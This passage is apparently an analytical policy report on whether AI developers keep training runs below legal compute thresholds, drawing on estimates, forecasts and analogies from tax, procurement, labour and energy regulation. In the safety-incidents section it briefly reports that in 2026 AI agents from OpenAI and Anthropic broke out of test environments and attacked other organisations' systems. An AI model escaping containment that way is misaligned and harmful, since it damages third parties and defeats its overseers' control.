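Only some of the models above a threshold are close enough to it for their developers to consider cutting them back. At the published compliance cost of $1.1 million, stopping at 10^25 made sense for runs that would ideally have used up to about 1.4 × 10^25, and the formula gives a count of about ten models in that range. At the American threshold of 10^26, even a compliance cost of $5 million makes stopping worthwhile only for runs up to 1.28 × 10^26, and the formula gives a count of half a model in that range. So in April 2025 hardly any developers could have cut a run back to stay below 10^26. Both model counts have probably grown since.

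### Why rough estimates hide a narrow bunch

If the developers of all ten models had instead stopped at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, exact figures would make this easy to see. There would be 14 models between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, where the formula predicts four, and none just above the threshold.

Now suppose that two-thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 1.5 of the true figure, with errors equally likely in either direction. Only about one of the ten models would appear between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25, and four or five would appear to be above the threshold. Some of these, along with larger models whose compute was underestimated, would fill the empty stretch. The estimates would form a fairly smooth curve, even though every developer with a reason to stay below the threshold had done so.

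The factor of 1.5 is an assumption, and the real errors vary a lot. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two estimates from Meta's own figures differed by only 15%. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish parameter or training token counts for their leading models, so outsiders have to estimate compute from hints about chips, costs or performance.

The way Epoch AI finds large models also makes it harder to test for bunching just below the threshold. Epoch carefully reviewed releases from seven companies known to have enough hardware, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, and looked at other developers more briefly. To find large models from lesser-known developers, it searched public test results for scores at least as good as those of the weaker models known to be above 10^25. This is a sensible way to find models above the threshold, but a test for bunching needs an equally complete list of the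 models just below it. The search may also pick out a model that used much less compute because its developer had unusually good methods.

### Figures for individual models

None of the models in this table has a published or estimated total just below a threshold.

| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6ND, from the developer's figures |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's figure |
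| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch's estimate |
| Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10^25 | Epoch's estimate |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Roughly 1.4 to 3.6 × 10^25 | Calculated from its reported cost |
| GPT-5 | Less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 | Epoch's estimate |

Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o have the same training compute total to two significant figures, although Meta and OpenAI built them separately. If a law had set a threshold at 4 × 10^25 operations, both models would have looked like clear cases of avoidance. No law sets a threshold there, so the match is a coincidence or a product of the error in Epoch's estimate. A model just under a real threshold should likewise not be treated as a case of avoidance until there is evidence of why its developer chose that size.

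Training DeepSeek-V3 took a third of the compute needed to reach the European threshold of 10^25, much less than DeepSeek could have used while staying below it. A model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, reaches 10^25 only after 45 trillion training tokens, about three times what DeepSeek used. It would need 450 trillion to reach 10^26. The same arithmetic applies to any open-weight model with a similar design, including those released in 2026. Developers like the design because each answer takes less computation, so many strong open models could be below the European threshold even if their developers did not know about it.

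Training compute is harder to calculate for some open models. Alibaba did not disclose the compute it used to train Qwen, according to Lawfare, so a company that builds on Qwen may not know whether its own model has crossed 10^26 operations, and neither may a regulator.

After the American business professor Ethan Mollick wrote about an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, Anthropic told him that it would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. The programmer Simon Willison quotes this correction on his blog. If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million, it buys 1.4 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the price assumed earlier, about $14 million per 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold and at most a little over a third of the American one, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't sized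 to fit under either.

### Why GPT-5 used less pretraining than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch's estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and at that rate GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining.

Transformer gives two reasons, neither related to the law. Researchers had found cheaper ways to improve a model than enlarging the pretraining run, and OpenAI was short of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. That would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" because the company also needed them to serve customers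 and run experiments.

A chip shortage is a good explanation for stopping well short of 10^27 FLOP, but not for stopping just short of 10^26, because 200,000 H100 chips running at the speed Meta achieved perform 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. If good evidence emerged that OpenAI had ended a run at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the decision would need a different explanation. Epoch's comparison doesn't provide that evidence for GPT-5. It covers only pretraining, so it doesn't show whether the model's total training compute was above or below 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI also released GPT-5 in August 2025, before California passed SB 53.

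The preference for smaller models is older still. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reported that the leading companies had kept releasing small and medium-sized models that year but few large ones. Larger models cost more to run as well as to train. Few customers would pay the $75 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude 3 Opus, its largest model, when the medium-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $15 and beat Opus on several tests.

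The same article repeats a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished training a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but didn't release it. Anthropic reportedly used it to write training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to score Sonnet's answers. This is close to the "incognito" teacher that worried Pistillo and Villalobos. However, the American rule with a 10^26 threshold at the time, Biden's reporting order, applied to training, so keeping the larger model private would not have avoided it. Bloomberg's reporting also suggests that the model may have been held back because its results were disappointing, since it found that all the leading companies were disappointed with their recent large runs.

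### Claude models below 10^26

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, reportedly said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some considerably less. He attributed this to better algorithms. The statement helped Anthropic's case for a lower threshold, which it was asking for at the time, because a threshold looks too high if most of a leading developer's models fall below it.

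Anthropic had little to gain from keeping models below the threshold on purpose. If only most of its models were below 10^26, then presumably at least one was above, and a company that has crossed the threshold once gains little by keeping its other models below it. Still, the statement is also what one would expect from a developer that was deliberately staying below the threshold, and the timing fits, since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

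The models that took "considerably less" don't fit avoidance well either, because a developer that wanted the best model it could get without the duties would stop just below the threshold. A company that had shrunk its models to escape a law would also be unlikely to ask for a threshold that covered them again. But Anthropic could also have a competitive reason to ask for one, since it already bears most of the costs of complying and a lower threshold would impose new costs on smaller competitors.

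It is unclear from McCandlish's reported statement which compute he was counting, and this could affect whether a model is below the threshold. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model is below the 10^26 threshold on pretraining alone. SB 53 requires developers to count both, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and puts the model above the threshold.

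Updates to a model raise a similar problem, because SB 53 counts the earlier training as well as the new training. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether McCandlish counted only the new training for each update. If he did, and Anthropic released several updates of the same model in 2026, "most" of them could easily have been below 10^26.

### How much better algorithms explain

Anthropic has made a similar claim to investors about its algorithms. In a presentation for its stock market flotation, co-founder Tom Brown explained that a "compute multiplier" of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute, and that multipliers build on one another, according to a transcript described in Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026). With a multiplier of 4, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would produce a model that once took 2 × 10^26, so better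 algorithms could bring a model's training compute below the threshold.

The real multiplier is unknown. A slide attributed to the presentation shows it rising from July 2024 to October 2026, but the vertical axis has no numbers and the points are labelled illustrative in a footnote. Omar Khattab, a researcher at MIT, said the footnote left the chart without content. Thariq, who worked at Anthropic until October, replied that the footnote was standard legal wording and that people should take the chart seriously. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, claims that the company could already retrain Mythos, a model from spring 2026, with a fraction of the original compute. He gave no figure, citing his confidentiality agreement. The more than fourfold rise in "compute efficiency" in the share offering is a rise in revenue per unit of compute, not in training efficiency.

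Better algorithms explain how Anthropic could build a strong model with less than 10^26 FLOP, but not why it didn't use the compute it saved to train a stronger one. In the earlier calculation, a method that makes every FLOP twice as useful doesn't change the ideal size of a training run, so something else must have kept the runs small. The cost of serving a large model to customers and competition for chips within the company are both good candidates. Anthropic may also have wanted to release models more often. Any of these would limit the size of a training run even if the company didn't consider legal thresholds.

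The two Anthropic statements are consistent. A model trained with more than twice as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be "much bigger" by most standards and could still be below 10^26. Anthropic does not give the threshold as the reason for a model's size in either statement.

### Forecasts of how many models will cross

Most forecasters worried that too many models would cross the thresholds. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that SB 53 could cover many more developers as computing improved. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. Epoch AI concluded that any rule based on training compute would need either to handle a large number of models or to raise its threshold over time.

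Kumar and Manning reached their median forecast for the end of 2028, 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26, in several steps:

1. Estimate how fast the total computing used for AI will grow. They gave one published estimate, 3.4-fold a year, three times the weight of the historical rate of 6.3-fold, which comes to about 4.1-fold.
2. Assume that developers use 40% of the total to train models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that.
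3. Divide this compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.
4. Count how many models end up above each threshold.

It is too early to check the forecast for 2028. Reaching its median would take another 135 models above 10^25 FLOP and 79 above 10^26, starting from about 30 and two. The years just before the forecast don't suggest a steady climb. The largest model of 2023 in the data was Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the largest of 2024 was smaller, at 3.8 × 10^25. Biden's reporting order already used a threshold of 10^26, but a developer trying to avoid it would have had no reason to stop that far below.

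If McCandlish is right about the Claude models, the forecast for 10^26 may turn out too high. The error would most likely come from the second and third steps. A developer that uses more of its chips for experiments and for answering customers has less compute left for training, and one that releases several medium-sized models instead of one large one divides its training compute differently. Kumar and Manning also mention that the law itself might discourage developers from releasing models above the thresholds, in which case their forecast would have counted too many such models.

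Comparing the forecast, which leaves the law out, with the eventual count would not measure that effect, because the forecast's ranges are much too wide. Kumar and Manning give a 90% chance that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 will exceed 10^25. A count of 60 above 10^26 would be 21 below the median but still well within the range, so avoidance by a handful of developers would make no visible difference.

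### Safety incidents and California's 2026 review

The 10^26 threshold also affects which accidents the public hears about. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models. The duty doesn't cover the developer's smaller models, even though it has crossed the threshold with another model. So if most Claude models of 2026 were below 10^26, California's incident rules did not cover them.

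This became a practical question in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' computer systems. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including how to extend reporting to incidents in which a developer loses control of a model. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points to a different gap in SB 53. The law requires reports only of incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has already happened, which means roughly 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in the case of a catastrophe. An attack that only breaches a company's servers could fall outside the law, however much compute was used to train the model. The lack of reports therefore doesn't show that either company had kept its models small.

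The agencies' answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. It recommends reporting more kinds of incident and cutting the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Reporting more kinds of incident would not by itself extend the duty to models below 10^26. That would require the legislature to change which models the duty covers, and CalMatters' list of the recommendations includes no new compute threshold.

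Summaries of the review differ on whom the new rules would cover. The governor's announcement, published by Random Lengths News, proposes baseline standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News describes standards for major developers of advanced models. This matters for avoidance because companies could not avoid a standard that applied to all of them by staying below 10^26. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The review's recommendations are not binding, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them until 7 December.

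### The data a proper test would need

The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. But the law doesn't require developers to publish their training compute, which is needed to judge its threshold. The November review recommends that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, but this wouldn't show how much compute trained a particular model.

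A statistical test would need the total training compute of every model within perhaps a factor of two of a threshold, including models kept for internal use, and all developers would have to count the same things. Even then, the small number of models would be a problem. If three of the ten tempted developers in the earlier example had stopped at 9.5 × 10^24, there would be seven models where the formula predicts four, a difference that could easily happen by chance.

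Developers' planning records would be far more useful than outside estimates. A single record of a developer cutting a planned run from 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP to 9.5 × 10^25 a week after receiving legal advice would be strong evidence that the threshold influenced the decision. A plan for 6 × 10^25 from the beginning, with serving costs as the stated reason, would be decent evidence that it didn't.

Developers can show outsiders such records without publishing them. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data, including how much training compute the company used in different areas. METR was studying how much AI speeds up AI research and did not set out to test for avoidance. According to METR's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of its report, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence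 that METR found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should. McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others move faster.

That objection is reasonable for training methods, but much weaker for a single compute total per model. Europe's AI Office already receives that total for models above 10^25 and can ask for the documentation of most smaller ones. It could therefore request the totals for models between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25, along with the original plans for any that ended up just below the threshold. It could then publish the number of runs that were cut short, without naming the developers.

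## Firms that split up or contract out to stay below thresholds

A developer that stops a training run early to stay below a compute threshold ends up with a weaker model. If it could instead split the run between two companies, or pay a contractor to do part of it, it might get the full-strength model and still have fewer legal duties. Companies in other fields have done both on a large scale. Public estimates of training compute would not reveal either arrangement, because they try to count all the compute that went into a model, whichever company did the work.

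### Japanese companies that divided themselves

Japan introduced a 3% VAT in April 1989, with a generous shortcut for small businesses. A company with yearly sales below 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) didn't have to work out how much tax it could reclaim on its supplies. The tax office assumed that supplies came to 80% of sales, so the company owed 3% of the remaining 20%, or 0.6% of sales.

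The shortcut saved money for any company whose supplies cost less than 80% of its sales. Suppose a company has sales of 900 million yen and spends 65% of them on supplies. It owes 3% of the remaining 315 million, or 9.45 million yen. If it splits into two companies with sales of 450 million yen each, together they owe 0.6% of 900 million, or 5.4 million yen. The owners save 4.05 million yen (about $27,000) a year and can keep the same staff and customers.

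*The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (Onji, 2009) describes this as a large firm masquerading as many small ones. The detailed figures are in an earlier draft with the same title (Onji, 2006). Onji compared the sales of about 14,800 companies a year, all in groups headed by listed firms, before and after the tax began. The share of companies with sales around 500 million yen rose by 12% between 1988 and 1990, and changes in the mix of companies explained almost none of the rise.

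The share of companies with sales between about 560 million and 1.08 billion yen fell. That range is much wider than the gaps economists usually find above a threshold. A company that shrinks to get below a threshold usually starts only slightly above it, whereas one that divides in two can start at up to twice the threshold. Onji found no such pattern when he repeated the comparison for 1998 and 2000, after the 500 million yen threshold had gone.

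He then examined 7,619 subsidiaries founded between 1985 and 1998 to look for companies created by splitting. The tax appeared to explain 10.7% to 12.7% of those founded between July 1988 and March 1991. Most of the response came within a year and a half of the tax taking effect. Smaller groups accounted for it, and large ones showed no clear change. A saving of $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company seems to have been enough to prompt splitting.

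One of the groups was S-Line, a trucking business with 41 subsidiaries. In November 1988, while parliament was considering the tax bill, it founded a company that shared a legal representative, telephone number and address with an existing subsidiary. Their combined sales were 529 million yen, just above the threshold. Onji estimates that this company and a later one saved the group about $93,000 over three years. S-Line merged the later company back into the older subsidiary in 1994, after the government made the shortcut less generous.

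Japan had rules against splitting. The tax office decided whether to count a new company together with its parent based on how the parent had financed it, who owned the shares and what the company did. Even a closely held company was taxed separately in later years if it was in a different industry from its parent. Onji thought firms could easily arrange the paperwork to avoid being counted together.

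He estimates that splitting cost the government about 22 billion yen ($152 million) in 1990. That was 3.4% of the revenue it lost through its special treatment of small businesses, as most of the money went to companies that were small anyway. Splitting couldn't have wasted more than the 22 billion yen, because a sensible firm wouldn't spend more on an awkward structure than it saved in tax. The waste was probably lower, because firms often split off their transport divisions, which could run fairly independently. The government responded mainly by reducing what firms could gain by splitting. It cut the threshold to 400 million yen in 1991 and 200 million in 1997, and brought the assumed cost of supplies closer to the actual cost.

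### Czech contracts priced below a limit

A rule that counts all parts of a project together can stop firms from splitting it to stay below a threshold, but still leave them able to underestimate its size on purpose. In July 2006 the Czech Republic let public bodies choose which firms to invite to bid for a contract, provided they invited at least five and the expected value was below a threshold. Above the threshold, they generally had to let any firm compete. The law compared the threshold with the value of the whole project, so a town couldn't qualify by dividing one building into several contracts. But the town estimated that value itself before the bidding started.

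Palguta and Pertold (2015), in *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, examined more than 45,000 projects from 2005 to 2010. After the reform, they found 581 more construction projects in a narrow band just below the threshold than a smooth curve predicted, as well as 501 more for services and 282 more for goods. In later years, the excess stayed at the legal threshold instead of moving up with building costs, so an ordinary change in what towns were buying is unlikely to explain it. In total, the excess equalled about 11% of the contracts that public bodies awarded through the new procedure.

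In the published version of the study, Palguta and Pertold (2017) report that the manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners. Some officials may only have wanted to save time on paperwork, but that motive does not easily explain the difference.

The public buyers set the figures here, though the contractors benefited. A client that hires someone else to carry out its planned training run could be in a similar position, because the client might supply the compute estimate that determines who has which legal obligations. An AI provider in Europe has less opportunity to exploit a low estimate, since it must keep monitoring total compute after training begins.

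### Staffing companies in India

Under India's Industrial Disputes Act of 1947, a factory with more than 100 workers needed government permission to dismiss any of them. (The limit was 300 until 1982, and some states lowered it to 50.) The rule covered only permanent workers, so a factory could hire people through a staffing company and send them back when business was slow.

Parliament had tried to close this gap in 1970 with a law that reserved core, year-round tasks for permanent workers. The government could ban contract labour at a factory that broke the rule. But the law didn't specify what would then happen to the contract workers, so factories risked having to hire them permanently. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that factories didn't have to do so.

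*Contract Labor and Establishment Growth in India* (Bertrand, Hsieh and Tsivanidis, 2025) uses yearly government surveys to track contract labor at factories. Between 2000 and 2015, contract workers rose from 21% to 40% of the non-managerial workforce at factories with more than 100 workers, but only from 14% to 17% at factories with fewer than 50. The increase at large factories began before the 2001 ruling but sped up sharply after it, and was larger in districts near established staffing companies.

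The 1970 law had failed at its main purpose, since many contract workers did the same jobs as permanent staff. The three most common occupations were the same for both groups, and in a survey of about 100 factories in the state of Haryana, most factories that used contract workers had them working alongside permanent staff.

These factories grew rather than staying at 99 workers, because staffing companies let them expand without having to seek permission for dismissals. A factory employed about 45% more people in years when it used contract workers than in years when it didn't. Some of that difference may come from factories hiring contractors because they were already growing. But the largest manufacturers became larger over the period, while service businesses, which the dismissal rule didn't cover, showed no comparable change.

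Bertrand and colleagues also estimate that easier access to contract labour raised the productivity of Indian manufacturing by 7.3%, a one-off gain with almost no effect on long-run growth. Their estimate was 7.6% in an earlier version, *Contract Labor and Firm Growth in India* (2021). The 7.3% figure depends on their economic model, in which the most productive factories had hired too few people because they feared having to dismiss them later. Contract workers still had legal rights to safe conditions, limited hours and a pension. Of those in formal jobs, 32% moved into permanent work within a year, the highest rate for any kind of employment other than permanent work.

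The Indian arrangement was therefore more than avoidance, because the duty that firms got around had been holding back useful work. Outsourcing AI training could raise output for other reasons, such as a contractor's better engineers, but escaping a duty to publish a safety framework would hardly make a developer more productive.

### What happened when Mexico banned the practice

Mexican manufacturers used staffing companies similarly, though no size threshold was involved. Employees in Mexico are entitled to 10% of their employer's profits, and the employer pays social security contributions in proportion to the wages it registers. If a staffing company is the legal employer, the workers have no claim on the manufacturer's profits. The outsourced share of manufacturing employment rose from 7% in 2000 to 21% in 2021, when the government banned firms from outsourcing their core activities.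 Firms could still contract out specialised services such as cleaning and security.

*Outsourcing Policy and Worker Outcomes* (Estefan, Gerhard and colleagues, 2026) compared factories that had outsourced core workers with factories that hadn't, before and after the ban. By 2024 the ban had raised workers' total pay by 16.4% at the factories it affected. Those factories' total labour costs didn't change, because they no longer paid large fees to staffing companies. The ban had no measurable effect on employment, output, productivity, investment or closures.

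If outsourcing had made these factories more efficient, banning it should have hurt them. Estefan and colleagues conclude that the factories outsourced to reduce taxes and other legally required payments. They think some of this was evasion, and propose a model in which firms exaggerate payroll costs and register fictitious supplies to lower several taxes at once.

The finding that the ban did no harm is less certain than the finding that pay rose. Estefan, Gerhard and colleagues (2024) reported in an earlier version of the study that the ban had reduced investment and made factories more likely to close. Neither effect appears in the 2026 version, which has survey data up to 2025. One of the researchers also works for Mexico's labour ministry, but the pay figures match separate social security records fairly well.

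Factories in India that used staffing companies hired more people and produced more, while factories in Mexico produced just as much after they had to stop using them. A regulator who wants to know whether an AI contractor serves a real purpose could similarly ask whether the developer's work would suffer if the contractor's staff moved to the developer's payroll.

### Large payment companies and small banks

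Splitting up a firm or contracting out its staffing leaves a link that regulators can find, such as a shared owner or workers on the client's premises. American payment companies have instead found partners they don't own.

When someone pays with a debit card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the bank that issued the card. The Durbin Amendment, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, required the Federal Reserve to limit these fees for banks that, together with their affiliates, have assets of at least $10 billion. The limit that took effect in October 2011 was 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, with another cent for banks that took steps against fraud. On a $50 purchase, the limit including the extra cent was 24.5 cents. Smaller banks had no limit, and in 2012 they received an average of about 43 cents per transaction, while large banks received about 24 cents.

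Chime offers accounts to millions of Americans through its app but isn't a bank. The Bancorp Bank and Stride Bank, both below the $10 billion threshold, issue its cards and share the uncapped fees with it. The payment app Cash App has a similar arrangement with Sutton Bank. If a customer makes 500 purchases a year, an extra 19 cents on each gives the app and its bank $95 a year to share.

The law counts affiliates together, so a large bank gains nothing by issuing cards through a small subsidiary. But an app company doesn't become a bank's affiliate by signing a contract with it. Any law that aggregates firms by ownership has this gap, and the firms could use it openly. Still, PayPal disclosed in 2021 that the Securities and Exchange Commission had asked whether the fees paid to the bank behind its cards complied with the rule.

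Even without the fee limit, Chime would have reason to work with a bank, because getting a banking licence is slow and expensive for a start-up. Small banks may also be keener to take on start-ups as partners, since they have fewer customers of their own. But the fee limit does make a small partner bank much more attractive than a large one.

SB 53 could produce a similar arrangement if the contractor, rather than its client, counted as the frontier developer. The law doesn't settle which of them would. At the computing price assumed earlier, two training runs of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year would cost a contractor about $420 million in total. If it charged only a little more than that, its revenue would stay below $500 million and it would owe only the lighter duties, however large its clients were.

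### Adding the pieces back together: American power plants

US rules for small power plants show most fully how regulators respond to splitting. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 required electricity companies to buy power from small renewable plants at what it would otherwise have cost them to generate it or buy it elsewhere. A plant qualifies only if its capacity is 80 megawatts (MW) or less. Congress expected some splitting, so the limit applies to the combined capacity of a plant and any others "located at the same site", and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides what counts as a site.

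In 1980, FERC decided that two plants were at the same site if they were within one mile of each other, used the same energy source and had the same owner or affiliated owners. A company planning a 240 MW wind farm could therefore divide it into three 80 MW groups of turbines, place them slightly more than a mile apart, and put each group in a separate company.

FERC treated the one-mile rule as final. In 2012 a local group in Wyoming challenged two neighbouring wind projects, Pioneer Wind Park I and II, arguing that they were really one. FERC refused to look beyond the distance between them, which was more than a mile. Electricity companies complained about similar cases for years, including at a 2016 FERC conference. They had to buy the projects' power, so they had an interest in making splitting look common, and they cited individual projects rather than a count like Onji's.

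In July 2020 FERC replaced the single distance with three bands for affiliated plants that use the same energy source:

- Plants one mile apart or less are at the same site.
- Plants more than one mile but less than ten miles apart are at separate sites, unless someone shows otherwise.
- Plants ten miles apart or more are at separate sites.

In the middle band, an objector can point to signs that the plants are one project, such as a shared grid connection, control room, lender, permit or buyer, or construction at about the same time. A federal appeals court upheld the new test in 2023 but told FERC to further analyze the environmental effects of the wider reform.

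The old rule probably stopped developers from simply dividing a wind farm with a fence, but it also gave them a new threshold to aim for. Leaving a mile empty adds to the cost of land, roads and cables, but costs much less than losing a guaranteed buyer. A ten-mile gap is far more expensive because plants that far apart can't easily share equipment, so a developer that builds them has actually separated its operations.

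Both versions of the rule burdened honest developers. The one-mile rule could treat two projects as one even if a company had planned them years apart for unrelated reasons, although FERC could waive it for good cause. Under the 2020 rule, a company with several solar farms in one valley must tell FERC about its affiliated plants within ten miles, and a rival or an electricity company can then challenge its status. Lenders dislike this uncertainty even when the developer eventually wins. FERC limited the damage by leaving existing plants alone unless their owners made substantial changes, and by relaxing the filing rules for rooftop solar companies, which would otherwise have had to report constantly.

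Idaho may have done the most harm by giving up on telling split projects from genuine ones. The state had let wind and solar projects that produced up to 10 MW on average sell power at published rates, without negotiating. Electricity companies complained that developers were dividing large wind farms to qualify. In 2011 the state's utilities commission reduced the limit to 100 kilowatts for wind and solar. That made splitting pointless, but a developer with a single genuine 5 MW project also lost the published rates.

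### Where the duties end up

Contracting out can have three results for a legal duty, and one arrangement can produce more than one of them. For instance, an Indian factory that used a staffing company no longer needed permission to end a worker's job there, but the worker kept their pension rights.

| Result | Where it happened | Conditions that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| The duty disappears | Ordinary VAT in Japan; permission for dismissals in India; the limit on card fees in the US | The law looked at one company at a time, or only at whoever held a legal role such as employer or card issuer, and another company outside the rule could take that role cheaply |
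| The duty passes to the contractor | Hours, safety and pensions in India; social security and profit sharing in Mexico before 2021 | The law also regulated the contractor, but the benefit depended on how well the authorities checked it and how much it could pay |
| The duty stays with the principal | Core workers in Mexico after 2021; affiliated American power plants within a mile of each other | The law looked at who used the work or owned the pieces, and arranging things differently had a real cost |

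Mexico's experience before the ban shows the risk in the middle row. Staffing companies legally owed workers everything a manufacturer would have owed them, but the workers got less because the profits they were entitled to share were in a different company. Similarly, an AI contractor that knows little about its client's plans could produce a transparency report with little substance.

Dividing a training run between two affiliates most resembles the Japanese case. A new company costs very little to set up, and SB 53 clearly combines affiliates' revenue but is unclear on whether to combine their compute. The reward would also be larger than the few tens of thousands of dollars that persuaded Japanese groups to split. But an AI split is easier to detect. A half-trained model is worth little until someone finishes it, so the weights have to pass from one company to the other, whereas the halves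 of a trucking business can each serve their own customers. A regulator that can inspect both companies could trace the transfer of weights, which is harder to explain away than a mile-wide gap between turbines.

An aggregation rule for AI could therefore add up compute by model instead of by company, as the European and Californian laws already do, though California's leaves unclear which company is responsible for the total. India's experience suggests that an unclear rule may restrain firms for a while. Factories there limited their use of contract workers to some extent while they risked having to take them on permanently, and expanded it much faster once the Supreme Court removed that risk. Developers might also wait for a court or regulator to interpret "initiated the training" before they rely on a contractor, so the absence of such arrangements in 2026 would be weak evidence about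 what they will do later.

Hiring an independent contractor is legally similar to the card-fee case, but a developer would have more to lose than Chime does, because it would have to trust another company with its training methods and the weights of a model that may be its most valuable asset. A subsidiary avoids most of that risk, but its revenue is counted with the rest of the group's, so for a very large company the commercially safest structure does the least to help it escape the heavier duties.

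Mexico kept responsibility with the company that hires the contractor by banning the contracting arrangement. The AI Act's phrase "has one developed" also keeps responsibility with that company, but without a ban. This puts little burden on an honest company, because it can still hire whichever contractor is best at training models.

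## The cloud and contractor chains AI developers already use

Many AI developers rent their computing, buy data and testing from contractors, or build on another company's model. They usually do so for ordinary commercial reasons, and some of these arrangements predate any compute threshold in law. The timing of each arrangement, the terms of the contracts and any resulting change in legal duties can help show whether developers were also trying to avoid a threshold.

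### Who owns the machines

Google, Meta and SpaceX, the parent of the AI developer xAI (now SpaceXAI), train mainly on their own machines, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. But Meta also rents from CoreWeave, a specialist in AI chips, and SpaceX rents chips to its competitor Anthropic.

The first four rows of this table come from the companies' own announcements and filings.

| Date | Arrangement | Compute thresholds at the time |
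|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI and becomes its exclusive cloud provider | None |
| September 2023 | Anthropic makes Amazon its primary cloud provider, and Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion | None; Biden's order came the next month |
| September 2025 | Meta agrees to rent up to $14.2 billion of capacity from CoreWeave through 2031 | Europe's; California's governor signed SB 53 the same month |
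| October 2025 | OpenAI commits to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services | Europe's; SB 53 not yet in force |
| May 2026 | Anthropic agrees to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month | Europe's, South Korea's and California's |
| From about 30 September 2026 | Anthropic signs leases for computing capacity under its own programme, with payments of $125.2 billion | The same three |

Anthropic's IPO filing gives the most detailed public picture of a company that rents its computing capacity. Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays as the suppliers deliver. Its deals with SpaceX total $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (UA.News).

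Estimates of the total differ widely. Forlini (2026) gives one of the lower figures in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, while MarketWatch arrived at $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* points out that the higher figure mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen, and that Anthropic redacted its own total. The minimum payments to the three cloud companies are the safest figures to use.

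These contracts are much too large for anyone to have sized them around a threshold. At the price assumed earlier, about $140 million for 10^26 FLOP, the monthly payment to SpaceX buys roughly 9 × 10^26 FLOP, nine times the American threshold. Anthropic's commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are each also large enough to cover many runs above 10^26 FLOP.

Anthropic's IPO filing doesn't give the size of any training run. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That would pay for about 42 runs of 10^26 FLOP, but McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models took less compute than one such run. The money could have gone to experiments, staff use of Claude, or large models that Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic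 manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides that resource among them.

### Reasons to rent

The simplest reason to rent chips is that buying them costs far more up front. A developer needs about 100,000 H100s to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would cost $3 billion to buy, compared with about $140 million to rent for the month. A buyer would also need a building and enough electricity, and a new grid connection can take years.

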